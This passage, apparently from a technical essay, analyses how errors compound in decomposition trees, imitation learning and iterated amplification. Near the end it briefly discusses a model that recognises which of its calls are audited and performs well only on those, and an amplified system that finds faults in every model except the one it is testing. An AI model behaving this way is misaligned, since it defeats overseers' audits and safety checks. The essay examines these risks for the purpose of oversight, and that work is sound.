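Take a node whose decomposition is valid, meaning that correct subanswers give the correct combined answer. Let *t*ᵢ be the optimal dual weights at the correct subanswers. Some of the supplied subanswers may be wrong. If the combined answer comes out wrong, the wrong subanswers form a sensitive block, because reversing exactly those answers changed the result. Their weights then add up to at least 1. If the combined answer is right, there is nothing to pay for. In both cases,

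(1 if the parent is wrong, otherwise 0) ≤ the sum of *t*ᵢ over the wrong children.

This holds for every individual set of mistakes, so it survives averaging over tasks, over judges and over any randomness in the answers:

P(parent wrong) ≤ Σ *t*ᵢ × P(child *i* wrong).

The weights add up to ρ, so dividing each by ρ turns them into probabilities. The right-hand side is then ρ times the error on a child drawn at random, with child *i* drawn with probability *t*ᵢ/ρ. In the drug example with the three re-analyses, the draw picks the question about the raw data 40% of the time and each re-analysis 20% of the time. The weights work like those in the proof for one-against-all.

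Each child is itself the parent of further questions, so the same inequality applies to it. Start at the top, draw a child in proportion to its weight, draw one of that child's children in the same way, and continue to a leaf. If no node has a ρ above some common value, then

top error ≤ ρ^*d* × (error on the leaf at the end of the random path).

This is an error reduction. Its base problem is to judge a leaf, its constant is ρ^*d*, and its induced distribution is over the leaves that the random path reaches when tasks come from the distribution of interest. The distribution over leaves can be unequal because *Learning Reductions that Really Work* allows nonuniform averages of base error, since one can resample the examples or weight them by importance.

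The reduction also requires less than stability, which assumes that every subanswer has an error of at most ε. With the reduction, a few very unreliable leaves do little harm if the path seldom reaches them.

Multiplying from level to level works only because the blocks are fractional. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013), in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, give each leaf the product of the weights along its path, and prove that these products still cover every sensitive block of the whole tree. The simpler count of non-overlapping blocks does not always multiply, although earlier work assumed that it did. Gilmer and colleagues give a function of six variables for which that count is 4 at every input, and show that when copies of the function are stacked, the count grows at a rate of 4.5 per level. A bound of 4^*d* would therefore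 be false for deep trees.

### Ten levels of three

Suppose every node in the tree of width 3 and depth 10 takes a majority vote, and the correct answers at every node are unanimous. Then ρ = 1.5, and 1.5¹⁰ is about 58, so a leaf error of 0.001 gives a top error of at most about 0.058. With AND, the bound for the same tree size and leaf error was 59, about a thousand times as large.

The figure of 0.058 can't be lowered without knowing more about the mistakes. An adversary can reach it by picking two of the top node's three children at random, then two children of each of those, and so on down, which selects 1,024 of the 59,049 leaves. Reversing all of them reverses the top answer. Each leaf is selected with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. So the adversary can leave 94.2% of tasks without mistakes and corrupt 1,024 leaves chosen this way in each of the others, and the error rate on every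 leaf is still only 0.001. Kulkarni and Tal list a general result of this kind: when the inputs at each level are unanimous, the constant for the whole is no smaller than the product of the constants for the levels. Independent mistakes would almost never fall in this pattern, but independence has to be assumed separately.

The bound depends heavily on unanimity. If the correct answers at every node split two to one, changing either winning vote overturns the result, so ρ rises to 2. The constant becomes 1,024 and the bound passes 100%. This is again a real weakness rather than an artefact of the proof, because the tree now has 1,024 leaves, any one of which can reverse the top answer. A few fragile levels are less serious. If AND replaces the majority vote at two of the ten levels and the rest stay unanimous, the bound is 1.5⁸ × 3² × 0.001, or 23%.

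The formula ρ^*d* assumes the worst node at every level, but sometimes no path can consist only of worst nodes. In a tree of objections, a claim stands only if all three objections to it fail, and each objection is itself a claim with three objections. A claim that rightly stands depends on three correct answers, so ρ = 3. A claim that rightly fails needs only one successful objection, so a weight of 1 on that objection is enough. The objections to a standing claim all fail, and the weight at a failing claim is on an objection that stands, so a path that follows the weights alternates between the two cases. The constant after ten levels is therefore 3⁵ = 243 rather than 3¹⁰. Gilmer and colleagues analyse the mirror image of this rule and find the same growth, by a factor of √*q* per level.

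| Rule at every node | Correct answers | Constant for ten levels | Bound at a leaf error of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 3 to 0 | 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 | 5.8% |
| Claim stands if all three objections fail | alternating | 3⁵ = 243 | 24% |
| Majority of three | 2 to 1 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | above 100% |
| AND | all yes | 3¹⁰ = 59,049 | above 100% |

### Weights that depend on the answers

Both ρ and the weights *t*ᵢ depend on the correct subanswers. An overseer doesn't have these, because people need the tree only when they don't already know all the correct answers in it.

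When every node is an AND and the claim is true, every leaf has the same weight and the constant is 3¹⁰. If the claim is false because the correct answer is no at exactly one of the 59,049 leaves, every node on the path to that leaf has ρ = 1. All the weight then lies on that leaf, and the theorem bounds the top error by the error there. A judge who always answers yes is wrong on only that leaf, but is also wrong about the claim every time. The relevant ε for that judge is 100%, which an average over all the leaves would not reveal.

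Auditing leaves chosen uniformly at random, without using the weights, works for unanimous majorities, because all leaves then have equal weight, but not for majorities that split two to one. In the split case, a judge who gets one of the 1,024 decisive leaves wrong in each task has an average error of one in 59,049 over all the leaves, yet the top answer is always wrong. So an overseer who can't rule out close votes and knows only the average leaf error has to use the same constant as for AND.

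Alternatively, the overseer can use the aggregator's largest ρ over all sets of subanswers, which is 2 for a majority of three. The overseer then doesn't need to know the answers, but the error must be at most ε at every leaf of every task, and no spot check can establish this for leaves the overseer has never seen. Li and colleagues instead use a debate protocol that computes the weights from the answers one debater claims.

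### Valid and stable at every node

Every decomposition also has to be valid, because no weight on the children pays for a mistake that comes from an incomplete split. One can add a term for this. Let η be the probability that the random path meets an invalid split at any given level. The same argument then gives

top error ≤ (1 + ρ + … + ρ^(*d*−1)) × η + ρ^*d* × ε.

With unanimous majorities over ten levels, the sum in brackets is about 113. If one split in a thousand is invalid, the bound rises by 11 percentage points, about twice the contribution of leaf errors at the same rate. Judging the leaves more carefully doesn't reduce this term. Li and colleagues address invalid splits in their definition of the aggregator, which may reject a decomposition that people can't easily verify and must give the correct result on any it accepts. This makes the people who judge whether a split is complete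 responsible for catching invalid ones.

Stability is the harder condition to meet, because it depends on the subject as well as on the skill of whoever splits the task. Beth Barnes, who described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, wrote in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the stability requirement excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Her comment concerned the earlier definition, but the corrected one has much the same consequence, since a proof with *q* steps is an AND with ρ = *q*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this. They hope that the important questions either depend on precise chains of reasoning or rest on many pieces of noisy evidence. They suggest that computers could check formal proofs for the first group while people and debaters handle the second. They also argue that one should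 distrust a conclusion that depends delicately on many imprecise human judgments.

Nobody knows how many questions fall into the second group. Brown-Cohen and Irving left open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice, and many ordinary questions seem to mix the two kinds. For example, whether a drug works may depend on dozens of studies, a few of which could be wrong without changing the verdict. But whether a particular trial report is sound depends on all nine checks in the earlier example. If the team chose its outcome measure after seeing the data, passing the other eight checks doesn't make the report sound.

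## When each subproblem depends on earlier answers

The bounds for a tree assume that its questions are fixed in advance, but in practice one answer often affects the next question. The model that Wu and colleagues trained on novels summarised its own earlier summaries, and a person using amplification may choose the second subquestion after reading the answer to the first. A reduction is adaptive if the problems it creates depend on the solutions to other problems it has created. The filter tree, which works in successive rounds, is an example.

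*Learning Reductions that Really Work* describes adaptivity as generally undesirable because it makes training harder to parallelize and lets early errors spread. The average base error is still well defined if the problems can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones. But nobody can list the base questions in advance and measure the error on them.

### Boosting

Boosting trains a series of weak predictors on one set of labelled examples and combines them by weighted vote. After each round, it puts more weight on the examples that the latest predictor got wrong. AdaBoost, the best-known version, chooses the new weights so that the latest predictor is wrong on exactly half of the data by weight, so the next one has to pick up a different pattern. If the predictor in round *t* has weighted error ε*ₜ*, the vote's error on the training examples is at most the product of 2√(ε*ₜ*(1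 − ε*ₜ*)) over all rounds. A predictor that is wrong 40% of the time contributes a factor of about 0.98, so 200 of them bring the bound down to 1.7%.

Boosting requires the weak predictors to stay at 40% error however hard the reweighted data become, but it has worked very well in practice. It changes how much each example counts but not the examples themselves, so the data already contain every correct answer it needs. In sequential prediction, however, an early mistake can lead to inputs that appear nowhere in the data and so have no labels.

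### Leaving the expert's path

Imitation learning trains a learner to act as an expert would. At each of *T* steps, the learner sees a state and picks an action, which affects the next state. The learner's rule for picking actions is called a policy. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records an expert at work and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the expert's action in each recorded state.

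Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the standard bound, which is that the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε. The learner stays on the expert's path until their first disagreement. Over *T* steps on that path the expected number of disagreements is *T*ε, so the chance of ever leaving it is at most *T*ε, and leaving it adds at most *T* to the total cost.

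With *T* = 100 and ε = 0.001, the learner leaves the path in at most 10% of runs and loses at most 100 each time, so the bound is 10. A learner can reach this bound if it makes all its mistakes at the first step, where it goes wrong 10% of the time, and never recovers.

Mistakes spread evenly over the steps do about half as much harm. Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, give an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a classifier predicts each bit of a sequence from the previous bit. In training, the previous bit is always correct. In use it is the classifier's own prediction, so one slip can invert everything after it until a second slip inverts it back. The expected number of wrong bits is

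*T*/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(*T*+1)) / 4ε,

which is about 4.7 for the same *T* and ε. If the classifier always saw the correct previous bit, it would get 0.1 bits wrong on average. When *T*ε is large, the formula approaches *T*/2, which is no better than guessing.

### Measuring error where the learner goes

The bound improves if ε is the error on the states that the learner reaches. The extra cost is then at most *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To prove this, Ross and colleagues hand control to the learner one step at a time. The expert first performs the whole run, then the learner takes step 1 and the expert does the rest, then the learner takes steps 1 and 2, and so on until the learner takes all *T* steps. Each change replaces a single action, in a state that the learner reached by itself.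 Averaged over the *T* steps, the learner disagrees with the expert in these states with probability ε. Each disagreement adds at most *u*, so the *T* changes add at most *uT*ε.

| Where ε is measured | Cost of one mistake | Bound | With *T* = 100 and ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's states | up to *T* | *T*²ε | 10 |
| Learner's own states | *u* = 1 | *uT*ε | 0.1 |
| Learner's own states | *u* = 5 | *uT*ε | 0.5 |
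| Learner's own states | *u* = 100 | *uT*ε | 10 |

If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, *u* is at most 1. It is also small if the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. If mistakes cannot be repaired, *u* is about *T* and the bound is quadratic again.

Training for low error on these states is circular, because the states depend on the policy and the policy depends on the states used to train it. Daumé and colleagues had already addressed this with SEARN, a reduction for structured prediction, where the output has many linked parts, such as a part-of-speech tag for every word in a sentence. SEARN starts with a policy that copies the correct tags from the training labels. At each state along a run, it tries every action, completes the output with the current policy, and records how much worse each action was than the best one. This gives a cost-sensitive classification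 problem, which a reduction such as weighted all-pairs can handle. The new classifier then makes a small, randomly chosen share of the decisions, and the process repeats until the initial policy makes almost none of them.

SEARN's final loss exceeds that of the initial policy by at most 2*T*ℓ ln *T* + (1 + ln *T*)*c*/*T*, where *T* is the number of decisions, ℓ is the average cost-sensitive loss and *c* is the largest loss a whole output can have. For 100 tags and ℓ = 0.001, the first term is 0.9 wrong tags and the second is 5.6. The proof also needs about nine million rounds of training, each of which moves one decision in a million from the current policy to a newly learned classifier. Daumé and colleagues call these settings pessimistic and instead use held-out data to choose the share of decisions moved in each round.

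DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the simpler algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Run the current policy and save every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in validation.

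The expert can also take some of the actions in early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that later policies will never reach.

### Why one of the policies must do well

Each new policy reaches new states, so it isn't obvious that the process ever settles. The proof borrows from online learning, where a learner commits to a policy π*ᵢ* in round *i* and only then finds out the loss function ℓ*ᵢ*, which an adversary may have chosen. Regret has a different baseline here. It compares the learner with the best single policy in its own class, picked in hindsight, and not with the best conceivable predictor. After *N* rounds,

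average of ℓ*ᵢ*(π*ᵢ*) ≤ ε*_N* + γ*_N*,

where ε*_N* is the average loss of that best single policy and γ*_N* is the learner's average regret. A no-regret algorithm is one for which γ*_N* goes to zero as *N* grows.

Ross and colleagues define ℓ*ᵢ*(π) as the loss of π on the states that π*ᵢ* reaches, so ℓ*ᵢ*(π*ᵢ*) is the *i*-th policy's loss on its own states, the quantity in the *uT*ε bound. At least one of the *N* policies does no worse than their average, so its error on its own states is at most ε*_N* + γ*_N*. Its total cost therefore exceeds the expert's by at most *uT*(ε*_N* + γ*_N*). Step 4 of DAgger, which fits all the data so far, is a standard no-regret algorithm called Follow-the-Leader. For strongly convex losses, such as squared error with a penalty on large weights, γ*_N* shrinks roughly as 1/*N*, so about *uT* rounds are enough to keep its contribution to the bound constant,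 ignoring logarithms. With *u* = 5, and with ε*_N* and γ*_N* both at 0.001, the policy's total cost over 100 steps exceeds the expert's by at most 1.

The table's comparison of 10 with 0.1 somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε*_N* covers every state that any of the *N* policies visited, and some of these may be much harder than the states the expert visits. Ross and colleagues assume that for any distribution of states, some policy in the class has low error. If none does, the theorem still holds, but ε*_N* is large.

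In their experiments, training on the learner's own states made a big difference. They trained a simple controller to steer in a racing game. With behaviour cloning, it kept falling off the track however many laps the human expert drove, because the laps were all alike and never showed how to recover. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, a position the expert never got into because it always jumped from further back. The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the only earlier output that mattered was the previous letter. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5% of characters.

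### What later theory changed

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the gap between cloning and interactive methods is smaller than it looked. They train the cloned policy with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models, which penalises a low predicted probability for the expert's action. With this loss, if the expert is deterministic, the model class contains the expert's policy, and the same parameters serve every step, the number of expert runs needed grows only linearly with *T*, as it does for DAgger when *u* is small.

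Their argument counts whole runs instead of steps. The learner and the expert visit the same states until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in a run is the same whichever of them is in control. A learner that departs from the expert in 0.1% of runs can lose at most 0.1% × 100 = 0.1. A learner that is wrong on 0.1% of steps may depart in 10% of runs, which gives the earlier figure of 10. The quadratic theorem remains true, but training with the logarithmic loss controls the error per run directly. Foster and colleagues also prove that under these assumptions no method, interactive or not, can improve on this result by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if *u* = 1.

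Interaction still helps in some settings, such as when each step has its own model. It can also help if the expert's work is counted differently. Foster and colleagues count complete runs, but *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts labelled states and proves that interactive labelling can then beat cloning if mistakes are easy to repair. Counting states fits human oversight better, since people answer individual questions. Guarantees are much worse for continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot's joints. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps for a broad range of algorithms.

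For oversight, the most doubtful of the three assumptions is probably that the model class contains the expert. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They measure the difference between two distributions over whole sequences by squared Hellinger distance, which ranges from 0 to 2. Ordinary next-token training can produce a model about *T* times as far from the target as the best model in the class. Any training objective that sums a loss over steps has the same problem, including the objectives used in online imitation. There is an estimator whose error does not grow with *T* in this way, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

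*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple class of models that generate sequences of bits. If an efficient algorithm must return a model from the class and the number of parameters can be large, the best error amplification factor it can guarantee is of order √*T*. The lower bound rests on a standard assumption in complexity theory. For *T* = 100, the factor is about 10 instead of 100, ignoring constants.

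In their example of the larger factor, a single parameter has to serve both a common prompt and a rare one that comes up once in *T* times. The rare prompt can add at most about 2/*T* to the distance, but it adds to the training loss at every one of its *T* tokens, so training fits the rare prompt at the expense of the common one. This happens without any feedback from the model's own mistakes, and more data doesn't help. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) shows that the factor stops growing with *T* if one measures distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. This is limited reassurance, because in the example from Jiang and colleagues even the best model in the class has a large divergence from the target.

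### Mistakes that stay in the context

When a language model works through a long task, its earlier answers become part of the input for later ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether wrong answers in that input cause more wrong answers. They gave models a dictionary that assigned an integer between −99 and 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. In each turn, a model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models in the first test, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

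Long inputs alone could explain a decline in accuracy, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with histories containing a chosen share of mistakes and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean history but less accurate after a faulty one. At a constant error rate of 0.001, a model would complete 100 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time. If each mistake raises the error rate for later steps, a rate measured on clean histories underestimates how often the model errs after its first mistake.

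Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to the earlier answers. Removing earlier turns from the input also helped models that don't reason first, though this works only if the next step doesn't need those turns. Prompting models to recheck their totals had mixed results.

Mistakes in the context still affect some newer models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared how often models solved each problem with a clean context and after wrong answers. With two wrong answers in the model's earlier turns, the correlation between the two solve rates was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the much smaller Gemma2 9B, tested on a different set of problems, the correlation was about zero after ten wrong answers, so its solve rate with a clean context did not predict its solve rate after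 the mistakes.

Models often recover from a wrong step, too. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted one wrong step into chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers, and made the models continue from there. The models reached a wrong answer in 27.8% of cases, explicitly corrected the error in 26.9%, and reached the right answer without mentioning the error in the other 45.3%. This means that *u* in the DAgger bound is often well below its worst case for these chains.

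Training a model on artificial mistakes seems to be a poor way to teach it to recover from its own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) inserted errors into reasoning chains and trained models to detect and fix them. Performance hardly improved even on simple tasks, because the models' own errors differed from the inserted ones. When a model did detect its own error, it often repeated it.

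Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained small coding agents on states the agents had reached. A student model and a stronger teacher took turns at random within each task, and the teacher supplied the action to learn at every turn. The 4-billion-parameter student solved 27.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and the 8-billion-parameter student solved 29.8%. These scores were 3.9 and 3.6 points above the best alternative, which also trained on the student's own states, so the margin probably comes from the teacher's turns, which kept early runs from failing, rather than from the choice of states.

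### Subquestions that a model writes

In a decomposition tree, the counterpart of a state is a question plus any earlier answers that shaped it. If a model writes the subquestions, the induced distribution depends on that model. Testing it on subquestions written by experts repeats the error of behaviour cloning, because ε is then measured on questions the model might never ask. An overseer has to run the current model on real tasks, sample from the trees it builds, and sample again after each round of training.

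Each sampled question also needs a correct label. Ross and colleagues could get one for any state. Their Mario expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, so it could give the right move even when the player was stuck against an obstacle. In handwriting recognition, the correct letter doesn't depend on the model's earlier guesses. A person can correctly label a leaf question if it is simple enough to judge and doesn't rest on an earlier mistake.

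Correct labels are harder to get higher up the tree. In the drug report example, suppose a model wrongly answers that chance alone decided who got the drug. The next question up is whether the team ran the trial properly. The true answer is no, but the subanswers may imply yes. Supplying the true answer requires knowing more than the subanswers contain. The aggregator can easily supply the answer they imply, but a model trained on that answer learns to pass the mistake upwards, and the error can then grow by a factor of ρ at each level.

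Some subquestions will be impossible to label, because they are too vague or because nobody available has the expertise. DAgger can't learn from these, and leaving them out of an audit makes ε look smaller than it is. Counting them all as errors is the cautious choice.

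## Amplification and the argument from average regret

Amplification takes its labels for the upper levels of a tree from the amplified system, in which a person works with copies of the current model. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2018 paper on the method, argued that this can work if the model has low average regret on the questions it receives. He made the argument that year in a long exchange with the computer engineer Wei Dai, in the comments under *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018). Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable account of his views.

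### From low regret to success on the task

X is again the model in training, and Amplify(X) is the combined system. Christiano's argument has four steps:

1. If the amplification procedure is well built, Amplify(X) succeeds at a task that is "not too hard" as long as X succeeds at certain subtasks that are also not too hard.
2. Some model that solves those subtasks well on average is within reach of training, and X has low regret against it. Christiano treats this as roughly the definition of "not too hard".
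3. So if one keeps running Amplify(X) on the task and training X on the subtasks that come up, X eventually does well on them on average. Amplify(X) then does well on the task on average.
4. The task may change during training, as long as a single model would have done well on the whole sequence.

As with DAgger, the average loss of X over *N* calls is at most ε*_N* + γ*_N*, where ε*_N* is the average loss of the best single model in the class and γ*_N* is X's average regret. Step 2 is the claim that both terms are small.

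Step 1 is a claim about stability. If the average gives each call its dual weight, the task error is at most ρ(ε*_N* + γ*_N*). If ε*_N* + γ*_N* is 1%, the bound is 10% for a task that needs ten correct calls, and 1.8% for a majority vote over nine calls whose correct answers agree.

Another commenter objected that average performance is a poor measure when decisions differ in importance. A single wrong character can crash a program, but matters much less if the program already contains a syntax error. Christiano replied that the overseer can set the penalties to reflect how much a mistake matters. The dual weights serve this purpose, which requires the overseer to know which calls are decisive.

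The argument has the form of a reduction. In an earlier post, *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano said he was interested in claims that if we had an AI that did one thing well, we could build one that did another thing well.

### Grading a random sample of calls

X can't learn from its calls unless something supplies a loss for them. Christiano proposes picking some of the calls at random and evaluating each by running Amplify(X) on the same question. Evaluating all of them would take a lot of computation. In the 2018 experiments, one amplified answer took between 3 and 10 calls to X, so evaluating every call, including those made during evaluation, would mean building the whole tree.

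Grading only a random sample of calls weakens the regret bound surprisingly little. Suppose the system grades each call with probability *x*, regardless of X's answer. Against any fixed comparison model, X's expected excess loss on the graded calls is *x* times its excess loss on all calls. A regret bound of *R* on the graded calls therefore gives a bound of *R*/*x* on all calls. This bound is 1/*x* times larger but covers 1/*x* times as many calls, so the bound on average regret per call is the same as for the graded calls. Grading 1% of a million calls gives the same average guarantee as grading all of 10,000 calls.

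Learning theorists call this setting label-efficient prediction, after *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2004). Regret on *k* graded rounds typically grows as √*k*, so the bound for all *T* rounds is of order *T*/√*k*. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) gives a better bound, of order *T*²/*k*² ignoring logarithms, for a learner that finds out the best action before it acts in each of the *k* rounds. With a million rounds and 100,000 queries, that is about 100 instead of about 3,200. The counterpart in amplification would be to use Amplify(X)'s answer in place of X's on every graded call, but this achieves the better rate only if the amplified answer is the best one.

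All of this depends on X being unable to tell which calls the system will grade. Zhu describes a similar arrangement as a random audit, in which the amplified system rarely checks thoroughly but punishes any subversion it finds very harshly. The threat works only on a model that weighs the risk of getting caught. The regret calculation doesn't require the model to weigh that risk, but it fails just as easily if the model can recognise an audit, because performance on the graded calls is then no evidence of performance on the others.

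### Dai's objections and Christiano's replies

Dai's most basic objection was that regret is measured relative to the best model in the class, so low regret is of little use if even that model gets most subtasks wrong. Christiano agreed that one has to argue separately that some model in the class does well. He expected to assume that machine learning can handle certain concrete tasks, which people can test in advance and which don't get harder as the model becomes more sophisticated. He also expected to assume that machine learning is good enough to do something impactful in the world. He would then argue that the subtasks needed to do the same thing safely are not much harder.

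The guarantee needs the second assumption only if dangerous AI is possible. But the assumption depends on a comparison of difficulty that nobody has worked out for a real task, and reductions sometimes create problems harder than the original, as one-against-all does for three classes on a line.

**Exponential bounds.** Dai also questioned the formal bounds. The survey Christiano had cited gives a bound of 2√(*dT* ln *d*) on the total regret of a learner that chooses among *d* options for *T* rounds and sees only the loss of the option it chose. If the options are the models in a class, *d* is exponentially large. Even for a tiny class of 2²⁰ models, about a million, the bound on average regret doesn't fall to 0.1 until the learner has seen 5.8 billion losses.

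Christiano replied that this formula conflates two quantities. The size of the class enters only through its logarithm. The *d* outside the logarithm measures the difficulty of exploration, which is how many answers a learner has to try before it gets a useful signal. Amplify(X) can remove much of that difficulty by demonstrating a good answer. The learner can then score every model in the class at once, and the standard bound for that kind of feedback reaches 0.1 after about 700 graded calls.

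That helps a lot, but it still doesn't give a usable bound for a modern neural network. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so the same formula requires about 550 billion graded calls. Networks learn from far fewer examples, and Christiano relied on this practical record rather than on a theorem. He thought all the evidence so far was consistent with ordinary training achieving a regret bound in practice, and said one could check whether it was working. Dai was surprised, because Christiano had talked of guarantees, and asked what would happen if a later task were unusually hard to learn. On Christiano's view, then, we would measure γ*_N*, but the measurement would cover only the tasks that have already come up.

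A regret bound limits total regret over a sequence of questions, so if X ends its training with 1,000 fewer mistakes than the bound permits, it can get the next 1,000 questions wrong without violating the bound. Dai considered deliberately drawing out the permitted mistakes during training, so that few would be left for deployment. Christiano called this extremely infeasible, because one would have to know the exact bound and find every mistake the model could make. He wanted to use the bound only for average performance over the sequence.

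Dai then asked what would happen if the questions changed after deployment, when human feedback might be very slow compared with the AI. Christiano agreed that X would need new training data, as any machine-learning system would. He hoped that people would only have to answer very simple questions, or none at all, so that new tasks at the top wouldn't create unfamiliar questions at the bottom. He put the chance of this above 50%, assuming that iterated amplification works at all. Once training stops, a regret bound doesn't protect against a change in the questions.

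An average over a million calls hardly changes if a thousand calls in a row fail. Christiano accepted this too, and answered that one could run the task 1,001 times, which would still be a tiny fraction of training. This works for a search, such as his main example, in which Amplify(X) looks for inputs that make another model misbehave. One success in 1,001 attempts is enough there, provided the overseer can recognise it. It doesn't work for a question like whether a drug trial was sound, because a thousand wrong verdicts and one right one would leave the overseer with the wrong verdict.

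In Dai's sharper version of the worry, Amplify(X) might be good at finding faults in every possible model except the one it is currently supposed to test, and its average performance over all models would still look fine. Christiano proposed to prevent this by making about half of the tasks repeated checks of whether the current model is safe, so failure on that model would ruin the average.

### Which subtasks the average covers

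That reply shows how much the argument depends on the choice of questions. Christiano's rule is to start from the tasks people care about and add the subtasks that arise when Amplify(X) works on them. Dai doubted that anyone could specify this distribution of tasks for a very capable future system. Christiano proposed collecting the problems the system actually meets and training on those, so nobody would have to specify the distribution beforehand.

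Each kind of subtask also needs a fair share of the training. Christiano and colleagues arranged this by hand in their experiments. One of their tasks is to find where an item ends up after *k* rounds of a permutation, a fixed shuffling of 64 items, for *k* from 2 to 63. For *k* = 45, the rule is to find where the item is after 22 rounds, find where it goes after 22 more, and look up the last round. The question for 22 leads to one for 11, then 5, then 2.

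Questions with large *k* all depend on those with *k* = 2 or 3, but a uniform choice of *k* would pick one of those only 3% of the time. The researchers instead first chose one of five size ranges at random, so 20% of the questions came from the smallest range. An average error of 0.1% then means that the error on these basic questions is at most 0.5%, compared with 3.1% under a uniform choice.

The labels also have to stabilize. They come from Amplify(X), so the label for a given question changes as X improves. Suppose the label is wrong for the first fifth of training and right afterwards. Any fixed model then disagrees with at least a fifth of the labels, so the single good model that step 4 requires doesn't exist. One can repair the argument by training X until its answers at one level are stable, and only then starting to average at the next. In 2018 the researchers used a milder remedy,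 generating labels with an average of X's recent parameters, and early tests suggested that this made training more stable.

### Errors over repeated rounds

Low regret on these labels means that X agrees with Amplify(X), but both can still be wrong. To bound the real error, let *e*ₖ be the rate at which X is wrong on questions that need *k* levels of splitting. Let δ be the distillation error, the rate at which X's answer differs from Amplify(X)'s on questions of any given level.

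Amplify(X) answers a question at level *k* by combining X's answers at level *k* − 1. If the split is valid and the person combines the answers without mistakes, the inequality for a single node bounds its error by ρ*e*ₖ₋₁. X is wrong only if Amplify(X) was wrong or X failed to copy it. Hence

*e*ₖ ≤ ρ*e*ₖ₋₁ + δ.

If X also makes errors at rate δ on the bottom questions, the bound after *d* levels is δ(1 + ρ + … + ρ^*d*). For ten levels it gives:

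| ρ at every level | Multiple of δ | Bound on top error at δ = 0.001 | δ needed for a top error of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1.1% | 0.45% |
| 1.5 | 171 | 17% | 0.029% |
| 2 | 2,047 | above 100% | 0.0024% |
| 3 | 88,573 | above 100% | 0.00006% |

With ρ = 1.5, the value for unanimous majorities of three, the bound of 0.17 is weak but not vacuous. It falls to 0.11 if the bottom questions are always answered correctly. With ρ = 3, the value for AND with three subquestions, the bound exceeds 1 at the sixth level.

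This growth comes from the depth of the questions, not the number of training rounds. Once X has settled at all ten levels, more rounds on the same questions don't change the bound. An experiment in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) is consistent with this, although it doesn't use decomposition. A small model, Llama 3.2-3B, went through four rounds of distillation on mathematics problems, making fresh attempts in each round. Its accuracy was 55.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, then 58.6%, 61.2%, 62.1% and 61.0% after the four rounds. Accuracy stopped improving after the third round, but errors didn't compound. The evidence is limited because the experiment covered only four rounds on one model.

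Depth is harder to avoid if amplification is to reach tasks far beyond what people can judge. Zhu discusses the worry that imitation loses a little each round, which might be tolerable once but not after 100 rounds. If each round adds a level, the recursion supports this worry. With δ = 0.001 and 100 levels, the bound is 10% at ρ = 1 but already exceeds 100% at ρ = 1.05.

Zhu answers that imitation only gets each new model started. Most of the assurance comes from reinforcement learning, in which the amplified system helps set the reward and questions the new model about its reasoning. This could lower δ, because a rater can punish dangerous departures more heavily than harmless ones. It doesn't remove ρ, because the rater still relies on answers from earlier models.

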